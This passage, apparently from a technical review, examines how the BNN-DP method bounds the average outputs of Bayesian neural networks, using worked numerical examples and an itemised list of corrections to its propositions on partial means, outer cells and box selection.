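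With a softmax output, the same difficulty arises one layer earlier, because V_K(z) is the average of softmax over Gaussian scores, which is not affine in z and has no closed form. Even a classifier with one hidden layer therefore needs bounds on V_1 over an unbounded set. For this reason, BNN-DP partitions the output scores and every hidden layer in classification, but only the hidden layers before the last in regression.

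Moment matching also avoids the unbounded set, but it doesn't guarantee a bound. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, work forward from the input and replace each layer's distribution with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance. This gives the exact mean and covariance for networks with one hidden layer but only approximates them for deeper ones. On the two-layer example, moment matching gives 0.2516, while the true value is 0.2512. This is much closer than the affine upper bound, but the method doesn't provide the size or direction of its error.

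Kuang and Lin construct a case where moment matching's error has no limit. Their hidden value is 2 when a standard Gaussian input is positive and 0 otherwise, and the output is α if the hidden value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The hidden value never exceeds 3, so the output is always 0. Moment matching replaces the hidden value with a Gaussian of mean 1 and variance 1, which exceeds 3 with probability 0.023. It therefore estimates the mean output as 0.023α, and this error grows without limit as α increases. The backward recursion never replaces a distribution with a Gaussian, so its bounds stay valid when hidden values are far from Gaussian.

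### Other activation functions

Theorem 1 and its corollary hold for any continuous activation function as long as the averages exist, but the formula for g is specific to ReLU. For other activation functions, Adams and colleagues propose enclosing the activation between two piecewise-affine functions and averaging those. Averaging preserves inequalities, so the two averages bound the activation's average from below and above.

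The averages also have explicit formulas, because any continuous piecewise-affine function of one variable with finitely many pieces is an affine function plus a combination of shifted ReLUs. For example, hard tanh equals ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1, so its mean is g(m + 1, r) − g(m − 1, r) − 1. The second term, −g(m − 1, r), is concave in m and r because of its minus sign, so a tangent bounds it from above and a plane bounds it from below, the reverse of the ReLU case.

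With finitely many pieces, this doesn't work for every continuous activation function, although Adams and colleagues say it does. A piecewise-affine function with finitely many pieces grows at most linearly, so it can't stay above x² on the whole line, for example. Tanh, sigmoid and the other usual activation functions also grow at most linearly, so they can be enclosed. For them, the activation step is no longer exact, because the enclosure adds an error that depends on the number and placement of its pieces.

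Some activation functions don't need the enclosure. Kuang and Lin give exact Gaussian means for several, including the sine, the probit function Φ(x) and the Gaussian error linear unit (GeLU), x·Φ(x). The mean of the sine is e^(−r²/2)·sin(m). These formulas could replace g in the recursion, but none of the three functions is convex or concave on the whole line, so the affine bounds would need another construction.

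### Which weight distributions fit

BNN-DP assumes a Gaussian posterior in which weights are independent across neurons and layers, though the weights entering a single neuron may be correlated. The recursion requires only independence between layers. The method uses the Gaussian form when it computes g and the cell probabilities.

Convolutional layers with Gaussian weights don't fit this description. They apply the same weights at many positions in an image, so although each pre-activation is still Gaussian, the pre-activations at different positions vary together. *Flipout* (2018) notes that, for this reason, the exact version of Kingma and colleagues' sampling method is limited to fully connected networks without shared weights. Adams and colleagues tested convolutional networks, but they trained the convolutional layers with dropout and used Gaussian weights only in the fully connected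 layers.

The recursion can use g for Gaussian dropout but not for standard dropout. Standard dropout multiplies each of a layer's inputs by a random factor that is either zero or a constant. The pre-activations are only approximately Gaussian, so a bound that used g would not be sound. Gaussian dropout draws the factor from a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance α. Kingma and colleagues show that one can interpret this as a network in which each weight θ is replaced by a random weight with mean θ and variance αθ². Given the layer's inputs, its pre-activations are exactly Gaussian, so g applies, and the hidden values are again unbounded.

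If the posterior consists of N sampled sets of weights, as with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the prediction is the plain average of the outputs of N fixed networks. Each sample sets the weights of all layers together, so the weights of different layers are not independent, and drawing each layer from a different sample would give a different model. So the recursion has to go through each network separately and average the results at the end.

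## How much tighter does a bound become with several pieces?

For a single hidden value, a second piece can remove half or more of the slack in a bound on the average, and a third can remove most of the rest. With many hidden values, a second piece can still help a lot, but tightening the bound much further can take an enormous number of pieces. Adams and colleagues give no worked example of either case, so the figures here come from direct calculation unless a source is named.

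### One hidden value

Let z = ReLU(ζ), where ζ is a standard Gaussian variable. Half of all draws give z = 0, and the mean of z is 0.399. Suppose the next neuron's weight and bias are independent standard Gaussians. Its pre-activation then has mean 0 and variance 1 + z², and its expected activation is

V(z) = √(1 + z²)/√(2π), or about 0.399·√(1 + z²).

Numerical integration over z gives a true average of 0.470.

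With one affine bound on each side over all of [0, ∞), the average of V is between 0.430 and 0.558. An upper line needs a slope of at least 0.399 to stay above V for large z, and a height of at least 0.399 at z = 0. The lowest such line, 0.399z + 0.399, has an average of 0.558. The average of an affine function is its value at the mean of z, which is 0.399. A lower line can't exceed V there, so its average is at most V(0.399) = 0.430. The tangent at z = 0.399, which is 0.148z + 0.371, reaches this limit.

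Now split the range at z = 2. If the line on a cell is az + b, the cell contributes

a·M + b·P

to the average, where P is the probability that z falls in the cell and M is the average of z with every draw outside the cell counted as zero. The contributions of the two cells add up to the bound.

| Cell | P | M | Lower line | Upper line | Lower contribution | Upper contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
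| [0, 2] | 0.9772 | 0.3450 | 0.133z + 0.376 | 0.247z + 0.399 | 0.4134 | 0.4749 |
| (2, ∞) | 0.0228 | 0.0540 | 0.368z + 0.155 | 0.399z + 0.094 | 0.0234 | 0.0237 |
| Both | 1 | 0.3989 | | | 0.4368 | 0.4986 |

On the bounded cell, the upper line is the chord between the endpoints of the graph. On the unbounded cell, it starts at V(2) = 0.892 and has the limiting slope 0.399. The lower line on each cell is the tangent at the mean of z within that cell, which is 0.353 for the bounded cell and 2.373 for the unbounded one.

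The certified range is now 0.437 to 0.499, and its width has fallen from 0.129 to 0.062. Almost all the remaining width comes from the bounded cell. The unbounded cell adds only 0.0003, because V is nearly straight beyond z = 2 and z rarely exceeds 2.

As this suggests, 2 is a poor place to split, because V bends mostly at smaller values of z, which are also the likely ones.

| Split points | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width |
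|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.430 | 0.558 | 0.129 |
| 2 | 0.437 | 0.499 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.457 | 0.484 | 0.027 |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.466 | 0.476 | 0.010 |

The best single split is near 0.8 and leaves a width of 0.025, about a fifth of the original. Another improvement that takes little computation is to give z = 0 its own cell, since half the probability is there. With no other split, this raises the lower bound from 0.430 to 0.455. The upper bound doesn't change, because the upper line was already exact at zero.

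### Published bounds over the whole line

Inventory researchers have studied a closely related problem. If a shop stocks x units and demand is standard Gaussian, the expected number left over is the average of max(x − demand, 0), which equals xΦ(x) + φ(x). This is also the expected activation g of a ReLU neuron whose pre-activation has mean x and standard deviation 1. *Piecewise linear approximations of the standard normal first order loss function* (Rossi, Tarim and colleagues, 2013) bounds this function from both sides for every real x.

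Rossi and colleagues divide the possible demands into N regions and replace each region with its mean demand, assigning it the region's probability. The expected leftover under this simplified demand is a piecewise-affine lower bound with N + 1 segments, each tangent to the true curve. The two end segments, the constant 0 and the line x, are unbounded. They prove that the largest error is smallest when the errors at all the breakpoints are equal. Raising the lower bound by that error gives an upper bound.

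| Segments | Largest error on the whole real line |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.399 |
| 3 | 0.121 |
| 4 | 0.058 |
| 5 | 0.034 |
| 6 | 0.022 |
| 11 | 0.0059 |

Going from 5 regions to 10 (6 segments to 11) cuts the error by a factor of 3.8. The expected factor for a smooth curve on a bounded interval is about 4, so the infinite domain makes very little difference here. This is because the curve approaches a straight line in each direction, which one segment can follow indefinitely.

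A bound that grows with the length of the domain cannot show that a fixed number of breakpoints is enough for a given error on the whole line. In *Precomputable Trade-off Between Error and Breakpoints in Piecewise Linearization*, Takazawa (2023) treats the same family of functions on an interval of width W and finds that about 0.35·√(W/ε) breakpoints are often sufficient for an error of ε. For ε = 0.0059, this gives 10 breakpoints when W is 4.7 and 100 when W is 470, and the number grows without limit as W increases. Yet Rossi and colleagues achieve the same error on the whole line with 10 breakpoints. The dependence on W enters when Takazawa bounds a region's error by its probability times a quarter of its width, which is infinite for an unbounded region. Before that step, his exact expression for the error averages the shortfall below the region's mean, which stays finite. For the outermost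 region in the five-segment case, [0.887, ∞), this expression gives 0.034, which matches the table.

For Gaussian demand with standard deviation σ, the errors in the table are multiplied by σ. In a Bayesian network, σ is r(z), so the error grows with the previous layer's values. The bound also still contains r(z), which is not affine in z. r(z) flattens into a straight line when there is only one hidden value, as in the first example, but not when there are two or more.

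### Two or more hidden values

Let the next neuron have n inputs z = (z₁, …, zₙ), independent standard Gaussian weights and no bias. Its pre-activation has standard deviation ‖z‖, the length of the vector z, so

V(z) = ‖z‖/√(2π).

ReLU activations are never negative, so the bound only has to hold where every coordinate of z is at least zero. V rises with slope 0.399 along each axis, so a single affine upper bound needs at least that slope in every coordinate and a nonnegative value at z = 0. The lowest such bound is (z₁ + … + zₙ)/√(2π). It is exact on the axes but too large by a factor of √n on the diagonal, where all coordinates are equal. With 100 inputs, that factor is ten.

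The bounds are less loose on average, but still poor. If the 100 hidden values are independent copies of z from the first example, V averages about 2.8, while the single upper bound averages 15.9 and the best single lower bound averages 1.6.

In the plane (n = 2), cutting the space into N equal sectors that meet at the origin gives a tighter bound. On each sector, the bound is the affine function that equals V on the two edges. Halfway between the edges, this function is 1/cos(π/N) times V at every distance from the origin.

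| Equal sectors in the plane | Sectors where z₁, z₂ ≥ 0 | Largest excess | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 41% | 12% |
| 8 | 2 | 8.2% | 2.4% |
| 16 | 4 | 2.0% | 0.6% |

The last column compares the average of the upper bound with the average of V when z₁ and z₂ are the ReLU activations of two independent standard Gaussians. Its values are well below the largest excess, partly because the bound is exact when either activation is zero, which happens in three draws out of four.

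### The worst case and the average

With 16 sectors, the upper bound is at most 2% too high, but the quantity being bounded grows without limit, so the gap does too. Halfway between two edges, the gap is about 0.008 at distance 1 from the origin and 8 at distance 1,000. Adding sectors slows this growth but doesn't stop it.

No other finite partition into cells with flat sides avoids this. At least one cell must contain a wedge that extends to infinity. For the gap to stay finite on that cell, the affine bound must have the same slope as V in every direction in the wedge. Take two different directions d and e in the wedge. An affine function's slope along d + e is the sum of its slopes along d and e, so the bound's slope along d + e would have to be ‖d‖ + ‖e‖. But V's slope along d + e is ‖d + e‖, which is smaller because the third side of a triangle is shorter than the other two together.

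A theorem of Ney and Robinson gives a more general version of this result. Dörfler (2022) restates it in *On the Approximation of Unbounded Convex Sets by Polyhedra* and remarks that the literature on unbounded sets is scarce. A set's recession cone consists of the directions in which one can travel forever without leaving the set. Polyhedra (sets with finitely many flat sides) can approximate an unbounded convex set arbitrarily closely exactly when its recession cone also has finitely many flat sides and every point of the set lies within some fixed distance of that cone.

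In the first example, with one hidden value, the region above the graph of V lies inside its recession cone, which is a flat-sided wedge, so both of the theorem's conditions hold. For ‖z‖ in two or more dimensions, the region's recession cone is round, so the first condition fails. No flat-sided cone is within a finite distance of the round one, because the distance between two closed convex cones is either zero or infinite, as *A polyhedral approximation algorithm for recession cones of spectrahedral shadows* (2022) notes.

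The average gap is still finite. In the plane, it is at most a fixed percentage of the finite average of V, and it shrinks toward zero as the number of sectors grows. It stays finite when the bound is passed back through earlier layers, because each step only averages the gap and the average length of z grows at most linearly in the previous layer's values.

The best bound can be very different under the two criteria, even with one hidden value. In the first example, the line 0.399z lies below V by at most 0.399, but its average is 0.159. The tangent 0.148z + 0.371 falls arbitrarily far below V as z increases, but its average is 0.430. The tangent is the better choice because a Bayesian network's prediction is an average.

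The shape of the cells also matters. BNN-DP partitions a layer's values into axis-aligned boxes because their probabilities are easy to compute. However many boxes cover the quadrant, one of them extends to infinity in both z₁ and z₂. Its upper bound must have slope 0.399 in each, so it is about 41% too high far along the diagonal, as with a single piece. Boxes can improve the average only by moving that cell out to where z rarely falls.

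### How the number of cells grows

Splitting the range of each of n neurons into k intervals produces kⁿ boxes. Two intervals per neuron give 1,024 boxes for 10 neurons and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for 64, the smallest hidden layer in BNN-DP's tests on fully connected networks. The backward step also computes a bound for each box in one layer from all the boxes in the next. If two successive layers have 1,024 boxes each, this involves about a million pairs of boxes.

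Placing the pieces better reduces the number needed, but that number still grows quickly with the input dimension. The known rates are for bounded sets. For a convex function on a bounded set in d dimensions, *Structure-Preserving Neural Approximation of Convex, Semiconvex, and Quasiconvex Functions* (2026) proves that the maximum of m suitable tangent planes has average error at most a constant times m^(−2/d). At this rate, halving the error takes 2^(d/2) times as many planes, which is twice as many in 2 dimensions, about a thousand times as many in 20, and over 4 billion times as many in 64.

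For ‖z‖, this is the old problem of approximating a ball by a polytope. The points where a piecewise-affine bound equals 1 form a surface with flat faces, and the closer this surface is to a sphere, the better the bound. Kur (2017) shows in *Approximation of the Euclidean ball by polytopes* that a polytope with N faces can match the volume of an n-dimensional ball up to a relative error of order N^(−2/(n−1)) if N is at least 10ⁿ. No polytope with N faces does better by more than a constant factor. In the plane the rate is N^(−2), which is why doubling the sectors from 8 to 16 cut the excess to a quarter.

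Below that N, the growth is somewhat slower. *Approximating the Euclidean Ball by Polytopes* (2026) finds that the logarithm of the number of vertices needed for a small relative volume error ε is of order d·log(1 + 1/(ε√d)). With ε fixed and d large, this is about √d/ε, so the number of vertices is exponential in √d instead of d. Volume is a strict standard in high dimensions, since a 10% error in the volume of a 100-dimensional ball means only a 0.1% error in its radius. A bound on an average may not need such accuracy.

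A close approximation to ‖z‖ can be described compactly by adding extra variables, but that description doesn't suit this calculation. *Rational Polyhedral Outer-Approximations of the Second-Order Cone* (Kocuk, 2019) builds on a construction of this kind by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski. The construction combines the coordinates in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on. At each stage, it bounds the length by repeatedly folding the plane, halving the remaining angle each time. For a final angle θ, the error factor is 1/cos θ, the same as for the sectors above. By Kocuk's formulas, 819 extra variables and 1,323 linear inequalities are enough to bound the length of a vector of 64 numbers to within 1%.

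An optimization program can use those inequalities directly. Averaging over a Gaussian is harder, because the method above needs each cell's affine function and probability. Listing the cells would bring back the very large number of pieces that the extra variables avoid.

### Do only a few neurons need splitting?

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the computation needed to refine a partition grows exponentially with the number of neurons. They argue that the refinement can concentrate on a few neurons, because only a few are generally active and these have the most influence on the network's output. They report that two regions per hidden layer were enough to certify robustness in almost all their experiments, even for networks with thousands of neurons.

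The argument is sound for a neuron that is almost always off, because its value is almost always zero and splitting its range barely tightens the bound. Splitting is also unnecessary where V is nearly straight over a neuron's likely values. If this leaves ten neurons to split, splitting each in two gives 1,024 boxes, which is manageable.

Splitting only a few neurons fails when many matter equally, as in the example with 100 hidden values, where the true average is 2.8 and a single upper bound gives 15.9. Using two cells, the box in which every value is at most 4 (which holds 99.7% of the probability) and everything outside it, lowers the upper bound to about 5.1. Splitting ten of the neurons inside that box into any number of intervals can't bring it below about 4.8, because on every cell the bound must still lie above the length of the vector formed by the other 90 values.

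In this example, putting one large box around the likely values helps most, and splitting a few neurons afterward adds little. The example is unfavorable because the weights have mean zero and all of V comes from their variance. In a trained network with smaller variances, the part of the error that comes from r(z) shrinks in proportion to the weights' standard deviation.

BNN-DP's two regions are of the same kind, with one a bounded box that holds most of the probability and the other everything outside it. When two regions were enough, the algorithm hadn't split any neuron inside the box. The experiments are therefore evidence that refinement was rarely needed to certify those networks, but they hardly test whether refining a few neurons would be enough when it is.

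## How is the unbounded region accounted for in the calculation?

BNN-DP puts everything outside a central box into one outer cell and adds that cell's contribution to the bound. When the box holds nearly all the probability, the true contribution is tiny, but the value given by the formula that Adams and colleagues print is not. In some cases that value is too low to be an upper bound.

### Two passes through the network

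The algorithm first goes forward through the layers to choose the cells, then backward to compute the bounds:

1. For each layer that needs a partition, it chooses a box of pre-activations that holds at least 1 − ε of the probability, for some small ε.
2. It can split this box into smaller boxes.
3. It treats everything outside the box as one more cell.
4. Starting from the output, it computes bounds for every cell of one layer from the bounds on all the cells of the next.

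The fourth step uses equation 9 of BNN-DP. Suppose that on cell j of layer k, the function c_j + s_j·z is an upper bound on V_k. Then

V_{k−1}(z) ≤ the sum over all cells j of [c_j·P_j(z) + s_j·M_j(z)].

Here P_j(z) is the probability that the layer's pre-activations fall in cell j, given the previous layer's values z. M_j(z) is the vector of partial means, with one entry for each neuron. Each entry is the average activation when every draw outside the cell is counted as zero, which the earlier two-cell table called M. The lower bound works the same way.

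The cells divide the pre-activations, but V_k takes activations as input. If a neuron's interval is [−8, −2], its activation is 0, which lies outside the interval. A line that lies above V_k on [−8, −2] may lie below it at 0. The bound must therefore hold for the activations that the cell produces, which means replacing negative endpoints with 0 before fitting the line. Adams and colleagues state the condition for the cell itself and omit this replacement.

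### Choosing the central box

Given z, the pre-activations are independent Gaussians with means m_i(z) and standard deviations r_i(z). If each of n pre-activations is within d standard deviations of its mean with probability (1 − ε)^(1/n), all n are with probability 1 − ε. For ε = 0.001, d is 3.29 for one neuron, 4.32 for 64 and 5.03 for 2,048, so the box grows slowly with the size of the layer.

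The same box is used for every z in a compact set Z, so its lower end for neuron i must be the minimum of m_i(z) − d·r_i(z) over Z, and its upper end must be the maximum of m_i(z) + d·r_i(z). Proposition 7 of BNN-DP instead prints a maximum for the lower end and a minimum for the upper end. If m(z) = z on [0, 10], r = 1 and d = 2.58 (ε = 0.01 for one neuron), the printed formulas give a lower end of 7.4 and an upper end of 2.6, so the box is empty.

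For a small input set, the printed formulas give a box, but it is too small. The example neuron from earlier has weight mean 0.5, bias mean 0 and both standard deviations 0.1. For inputs in [0.9, 1.1] and ε = 0.01, the correct box is [0.10, 0.93]. The printed formulas give [0.17, 0.80], which contains only 94.6% of the probability when the input is 1.1.

This error affects tightness more than soundness. Equation 9 holds for any partition, so a box that is too small still gives a sound bound if the algorithm computes the cell probabilities correctly instead of assuming 1 − ε.

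Correcting the error makes the problems in Proposition 7 harder to solve. As printed, both are convex minimization problems (one after a change of sign), which gradient descent can solve, as Adams and colleagues remark. The corrected problems are not. Because r_i is convex, the correct upper end is the maximum of a convex function, and finding it over a box may require checking every corner. A simple alternative is to add d times the largest r_i to the largest m_i for the upper end, and subtract it from the smallest m_i for the lower end. The resulting box is slightly larger but still valid, and for uncorrelated weights it requires only one-variable calculations.

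### The probability and partial mean of a bounded cell

Because the neurons are independent given z, the probability of a box is a product of one factor per neuron. For a neuron with interval [a, b], let t_a = (a − m)/r and t_b = (b − m)/r be the two ends measured in standard deviations from the mean. The neuron's factor is then

Φ(t_b) − Φ(t_a).

Lemma 3 of BNN-DP gives the same product in terms of the error function, which is related to Φ by erf(x/√2) = 2Φ(x) − 1.

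For the partial mean, take 0 ≤ a < b first, so that ReLU has no effect inside the interval. Write the pre-activation as m + r·t with t standard Gaussian, and integrate (m + r·t)·φ(t) from t_a to t_b. The first term gives m times the probability above. For the second, the derivative of φ(t) is −t·φ(t), so the integral of t·φ(t) is φ(t_a) − φ(t_b). The result is

m·[Φ(t_b) − Φ(t_a)] + r·[φ(t_a) − φ(t_b)].

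If a is negative, the formula uses 0 instead, because negative pre-activations contribute nothing. If b is also negative, the partial mean is zero. For a standard Gaussian pre-activation and the interval [0, 2], the formula gives 0.399 − 0.054 = 0.345, the value used in the earlier two-cell example.

In a layer with several neurons, a draw counts only if every neuron falls in its interval. The partial mean for one neuron is therefore the expression above multiplied by the probability factors of all the others. The proof of Proposition 4 leaves these factors out. With only a central box and an outer cell, the product of the missing factors is at least 1 − ε, so the effect is small, but it can be large with a refined box. Suppose two neurons have standard Gaussian pre-activations, V is the first neuron's activation, and each neuron's range is split at 1. Adding up the four cells without the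 factors gives 0.798, twice the true average of 0.399, so it would be unsound as a lower bound.

BNN-DP needs bounds that hold for every z in a cell of the previous layer, so it bounds each probability between two constants. Bounding the probabilities separately ignores that they add up to one. For the example neuron with inputs in [0.9, 1.1], the box [0.10, 0.93] has a probability between 0.994 and 0.996, and the outer cell has the rest. Adding 100 to the network's output bias should move both ends of the certified range by exactly 100, but with separate constants it also widens the range by about 0.5. Replacing the outer cell's probability with one minus that of the box before computing the constants avoids the widening.

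### The outer cell

On an unbounded interval [a, ∞) with a ≥ 0, the terms at t_b vanish. With t = (a − m)/r and Q(t) = 1 − Φ(t), the upper tail probability, the partial mean is exactly

m·Q(t) + r·φ(t).

Both terms shrink extremely fast as a moves out. Adams and colleagues justify Proposition 5 by this fast decay, but the bound that they derive discards it. They replace Q(t) with ½ and φ(t) with its largest value, 1/√(2π), which gives

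½·max(m, 0) + r/√(2π).

This expression doesn't depend on a. For m = 0 and r = 1, it compares with the exact value as follows:

| Start of the outer cell, a | Exact partial mean | Proposition 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.399 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.399 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.399 |
| 3 | 0.0044 | 0.399 |
| 4 | 0.00013 | 0.399 |

The loss can exceed the entire gain from partitioning. The next table gives upper bounds for three networks from the earlier sections. The first has a single hidden value, with cells [0, 2] and (2, ∞). The second is the regression network with two hidden layers of one neuron each at x = 1, with a central box that holds 99.9% of the probability. The third has 100 hidden values and a box in which each value is at most 4.

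| Network | True average | One affine piece | Two cells, exact partial mean | Two cells, Proposition 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden value | 0.470 | 0.558 | 0.499 | 0.636 |
| Two hidden layers | 0.251 | 0.290 | 0.266 | 0.419 |
| 100 hidden values | 2.8 | 15.9 | 5.1 | 21 |

In all three, the two-cell bound with Proposition 5 is worse than the bound with no partition. A larger box wouldn't help, because the outer cell's slope multiplies a partial mean that doesn't change with the size of the box.

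Proposition 5 also omits a condition. When m is positive, its bound holds only if a is at least m, because the exact partial mean falls as a rises and equals the printed bound, ½m + r/√(2π), at a = m. For example, with m = 10, r = 1 and a = 0, the partial mean is about 10 but the bound is 5.4. When m is zero or negative, the bound always holds.

The mistake occurs in equation 15 of the proof. For ReLU, the integral must start at a or 0, whichever is larger, so a negative a should be replaced with 0 before converting to standard deviations. Adams and colleagues convert first and then replace negative values with 0. This starts the integral at the mean, m, whenever a is below it, which omits everything between a and m.

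Proposition 5 describes a region of the form [a, ∞), whereas the outer cell is the complement of a box. The cell includes draws in which one neuron is far outside its interval and all the others have ordinary values. For a given neuron, the cell's exact partial mean is the neuron's overall mean activation, g(m, r), minus its partial mean over the box. For 64 neurons with standard Gaussian pre-activations and ε = 0.001, this is 0.00043, about a thousandth of the 0.399 from Proposition 5. Most of it comes from draws in which some other neuron is outside its interval.

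To get a bound for every z in a compact set, one can add two small quantities. This is better than relaxing g and the box's partial mean separately and subtracting, because the relaxation errors could be much larger than the difference. The first quantity is an upper bound on the neuron's own partial mean outside its interval. Above the interval, m·Q(t) + r·φ(t) increases with both m and r as long as a is at least m, so its value at the largest m and r is a valid constant bound. Below the interval, the activation is at most the interval's lower end, so the lower end times the probability of being below it is also a valid bound. The second quantity is the neuron's largest mean activation times the largest probability that another neuron is outside its interval. For the example neuron alone, with inputs in [0.9, 1.1] and the box [0.10, 0.93], the bound on the upper tail is 0.005, while Proposition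 5 gives up to 0.33.

### When the previous layer's values are also unbounded

The calculation so far assumed that z, the previous layer's values, lies in a compact set. This is true at the first layer, where z is an input in T. At later layers, the algorithm must bound V_{k−1} on every cell of layer k − 1, including the outer one. Proposition 2 can't provide the upper bound on the outer cell, because it assumes a compact set. The appendix of BNN-DP also describes the backward step as acting on a compact set, but the printed algorithm runs it on every cell.

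This gap already appears in regression networks with two hidden layers. The algorithm leaves the last hidden layer as a single cell, so the function to bound on the first layer's outer cell is a weighted sum of mean activations g(m(z), r(z)), with z unbounded. For ReLU networks, the gap is easy to close because z is never negative. For any weights w_i, bias w_0 and nonnegative z,

ReLU(w_0 + w_1·z_1 + … + w_n·z_n) ≤ ReLU(w_0) + ReLU(w_1)·z_1 + … + ReLU(w_n)·z_n.

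Let μ_i and τ_i be the mean and standard deviation of w_i. Averaging both sides over the weights gives

g(m(z), r(z)) ≤ g(μ_0, τ_0) + g(μ_1, τ_1)·z_1 + … + g(μ_n, τ_n)·z_n.

This is an affine upper bound for all z ≥ 0. No such bound can have a smaller constant or slope, because this one equals the function at z = 0 and matches its growth rate along each axis. For the example neuron, the bound is 0.04 + 0.5z, as found earlier. The tangent used as a lower bound already holds for every z.

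With three or more hidden layers, the missing condition in Proposition 5 also matters, because when z lies in one layer's outer cell, the mean of the next layer can lie far outside the next layer's box. Suppose the example neuron's box ends at 4 and z = 20. Its pre-activation then has mean 10 and standard deviation 2, so nearly all of its probability is in the outer cell. The partial mean above 4 is 10.0, but Proposition 5 gives 5.8. With only two hidden layers, the algorithm averages over an outer cell only for inputs in T, and a correctly chosen box always contains the mean for those inputs.

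The final number may well still be an upper bound, because values like z = 20 have negligible probability and the bound in Proposition 5 is much too high at the likely values, but the proof no longer guarantees it. For outer cells, the affine bound above can replace Proposition 5, since a partial mean of a ReLU never exceeds the whole mean.

That bound becomes looser with every layer. In a layer of 64 inputs whose weights have mean zero and standard deviation 0.125, the slopes add up to 64 × 0.399 × 0.125, or about 3.2. If every layer is like this, the bound grows by about that factor each time it is passed back through one. A smaller ε can offset this growth without widening the box much. For 64 neurons, reducing ε from 0.001 to 0.000001 widens the box by less than a third, from 4.32 to 5.65 standard deviations on each side. With the exact partial mean, the same reduction shrinks the outer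 cell's contribution by roughly a factor of a thousand.

### Misprints and errors of substance

The preprint and the published conference version have the same formulas in Propositions 4, 5 and 7, and the publisher's page lists no correction. Some of the errors are clearly misprints. For example, the first two terms in the statement of Proposition 4 are identical and cancel. For a standard Gaussian pre-activation on [0, 2], this leaves −0.046, although a partial mean of a ReLU can't be negative. In the appendix, the two terms are different, but their signs are wrong and the result is −1.66. The line before it is correct, so the error was made when that line was rewritten.

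| Place | Fault | Kind and effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemma 3 | Brackets missing around the difference in each factor | Misprint; correct in the appendix | Add the brackets |
| Proposition 4, formula | Repeated term in the statement, wrong signs in the appendix | Misprint; meaningless values | For 0 ≤ a < b: E[ReLU(ζ − a)] − E[ReLU(ζ − b)] + a·P[ζ ≥ a] − b·P[ζ ≥ b], where ζ is the pre-activation |
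| Proposition 4, proof | Other neurons' probabilities missing | Error; can make bounds unsound | Multiply by them |
| Proposition 5 | No condition on a, and no decay | Error; unsound for a below a positive m, very loose elsewhere | Use the exact partial mean, or an affine bound on the whole mean |
| Proposition 7 | Minimum and maximum exchanged | Error; box too small or empty | Exchange them, and enlarge the box if the exact maximum is hard to find |
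| Proposition 2, as applied | No upper bound for the unbounded cell | Gap in the proof | Use the affine bound for z ≥ 0 |

These faults are in the printed mathematics. The software may still use correct formulas, so the table alone doesn't show that the published experimental results are wrong. But anyone who implements BNN-DP from the text needs to make the repairs first.

### Why classification is easier

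Because softmax scores lie between 0 and 1, any draw, however extreme, adds at most its probability to a classifier's average output. Proposition 6 divides the space of raw output scores into cells. To get a lower bound on a class's average softmax score, it multiplies the smallest softmax score in each cell by the cell's probability and adds up the results. The upper bound uses the largest score in each cell instead. On a box, the softmax score for class i is largest when its raw score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible. On the outer cell, BNN-DP uses 0 as the smallest score and 1 as the largest.

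The same limits apply at every hidden layer because each value function is an average of softmax scores. Setting the bounds to 0 and 1 on every outer cell widens the range by at most ε per layer, or (K + 1)·ε in total for K hidden layers and the output. With three hidden layers and ε = 0.001, the total is at most 0.004. This calculation doesn't require partial means or Proposition 5.

In regression, the output has no such limits, so an outer cell generally needs a sloping bound. Its contribution then depends on both how likely the draws are and how far out they lie. The exact partial mean keeps the contribution small, but a small ε alone doesn't guarantee this, because the slope may be large.

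In classification, the softmax bounds are constant on each cell, and the algorithm as printed multiplies them by constant bounds on the cell probabilities. The slopes are therefore zero at the output and stay zero at every earlier layer. The resulting bounds are piecewise constant, so they can't follow changes in the prediction within a cell, and only smaller cells can make them tighter.

Corollary 6.1 gives a shortcut when the output has just two cells, a box and everything outside it. To show that class i has at least as high an average softmax score as class j, it compares class i's lowest raw score in the box with class j's highest. The gap must be large enough to outweigh the chance that the scores fall outside the box, where class j might get the entire softmax score.

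If p is the probability of the box, the average of class j's softmax score minus class i's is at most p times the largest difference inside the box, plus 1 − p. It is therefore enough that class i leads everywhere in the box by at least (1 − p)/p. Write a_l and b_l for the lowest and highest raw scores of class l in the box. Inside it, the lead of class i is at least

(e^(a_i) − e^(b_j)) / (e^(b_1) + … + e^(b_n)),

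provided that the numerator is positive. Corollary 6.1 requires this quantity to be at least (1 − p)/p. To certify a whole set T, p must be a lower bound on the probability that holds for every input in T.

The corollary is sound, but it can be tightened without extra computation. Its denominator uses the highest score of class i, while its numerator uses the lowest. Adams and colleagues make this simplification to avoid the exhaustive enumeration they believe is needed to find the exact smallest lead. A box needs no enumeration, because the lead of class i over class j rises with the score of class i, falls with the score of class j and, while class i is ahead, shrinks as the other classes' scores rise. The smallest lead therefore occurs when class i has its lowest score and every other class has its highest, so e^(a_i) can replace e^(b_i) in the denominator.

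Suppose there are three classes, the raw score of class i lies between 2 and 4, and the other two scores lie between 0 and 1. Corollary 6.1 then certifies class i only if the box holds at least 92.8% of the probability. If the exact smallest lead is used instead, 73.3% is enough.

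## What is lost when the distribution is cut off?

The outer cell makes BNN-DP complicated, and several methods avoid it by giving the weights a bounded support. The simplest way is to truncate the distribution by discarding every draw in which some weight lies more than, say, three standard deviations from its mean. All hidden values then have finite limits, and the usual tools for bounded sets apply. The resulting bounds hold for the truncated distribution. Whether we can use them to draw conclusions about the original distribution depends on how much probability the truncation removed and on whether the network's output is bounded.

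### One function for each layer

Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, the functional Lagrangian (FL), which Adams and colleagues later used as their baseline. Suppose that a network passes random values y₁, …, yₙ from stage to stage and that we want an upper bound on the average of c(yₙ), where c could be one class's softmax score. FL chooses a function λₖ for each stage. For any choice,

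E[c(yₙ)] = E[λ₁(y₁)] + the sum over k < n of E[λₖ₊₁(yₖ₊₁) − λₖ(yₖ)] + E[c(yₙ) − λₙ(yₙ)],

because everything on the right cancels except E[c(yₙ)]. An average can't exceed a maximum, so

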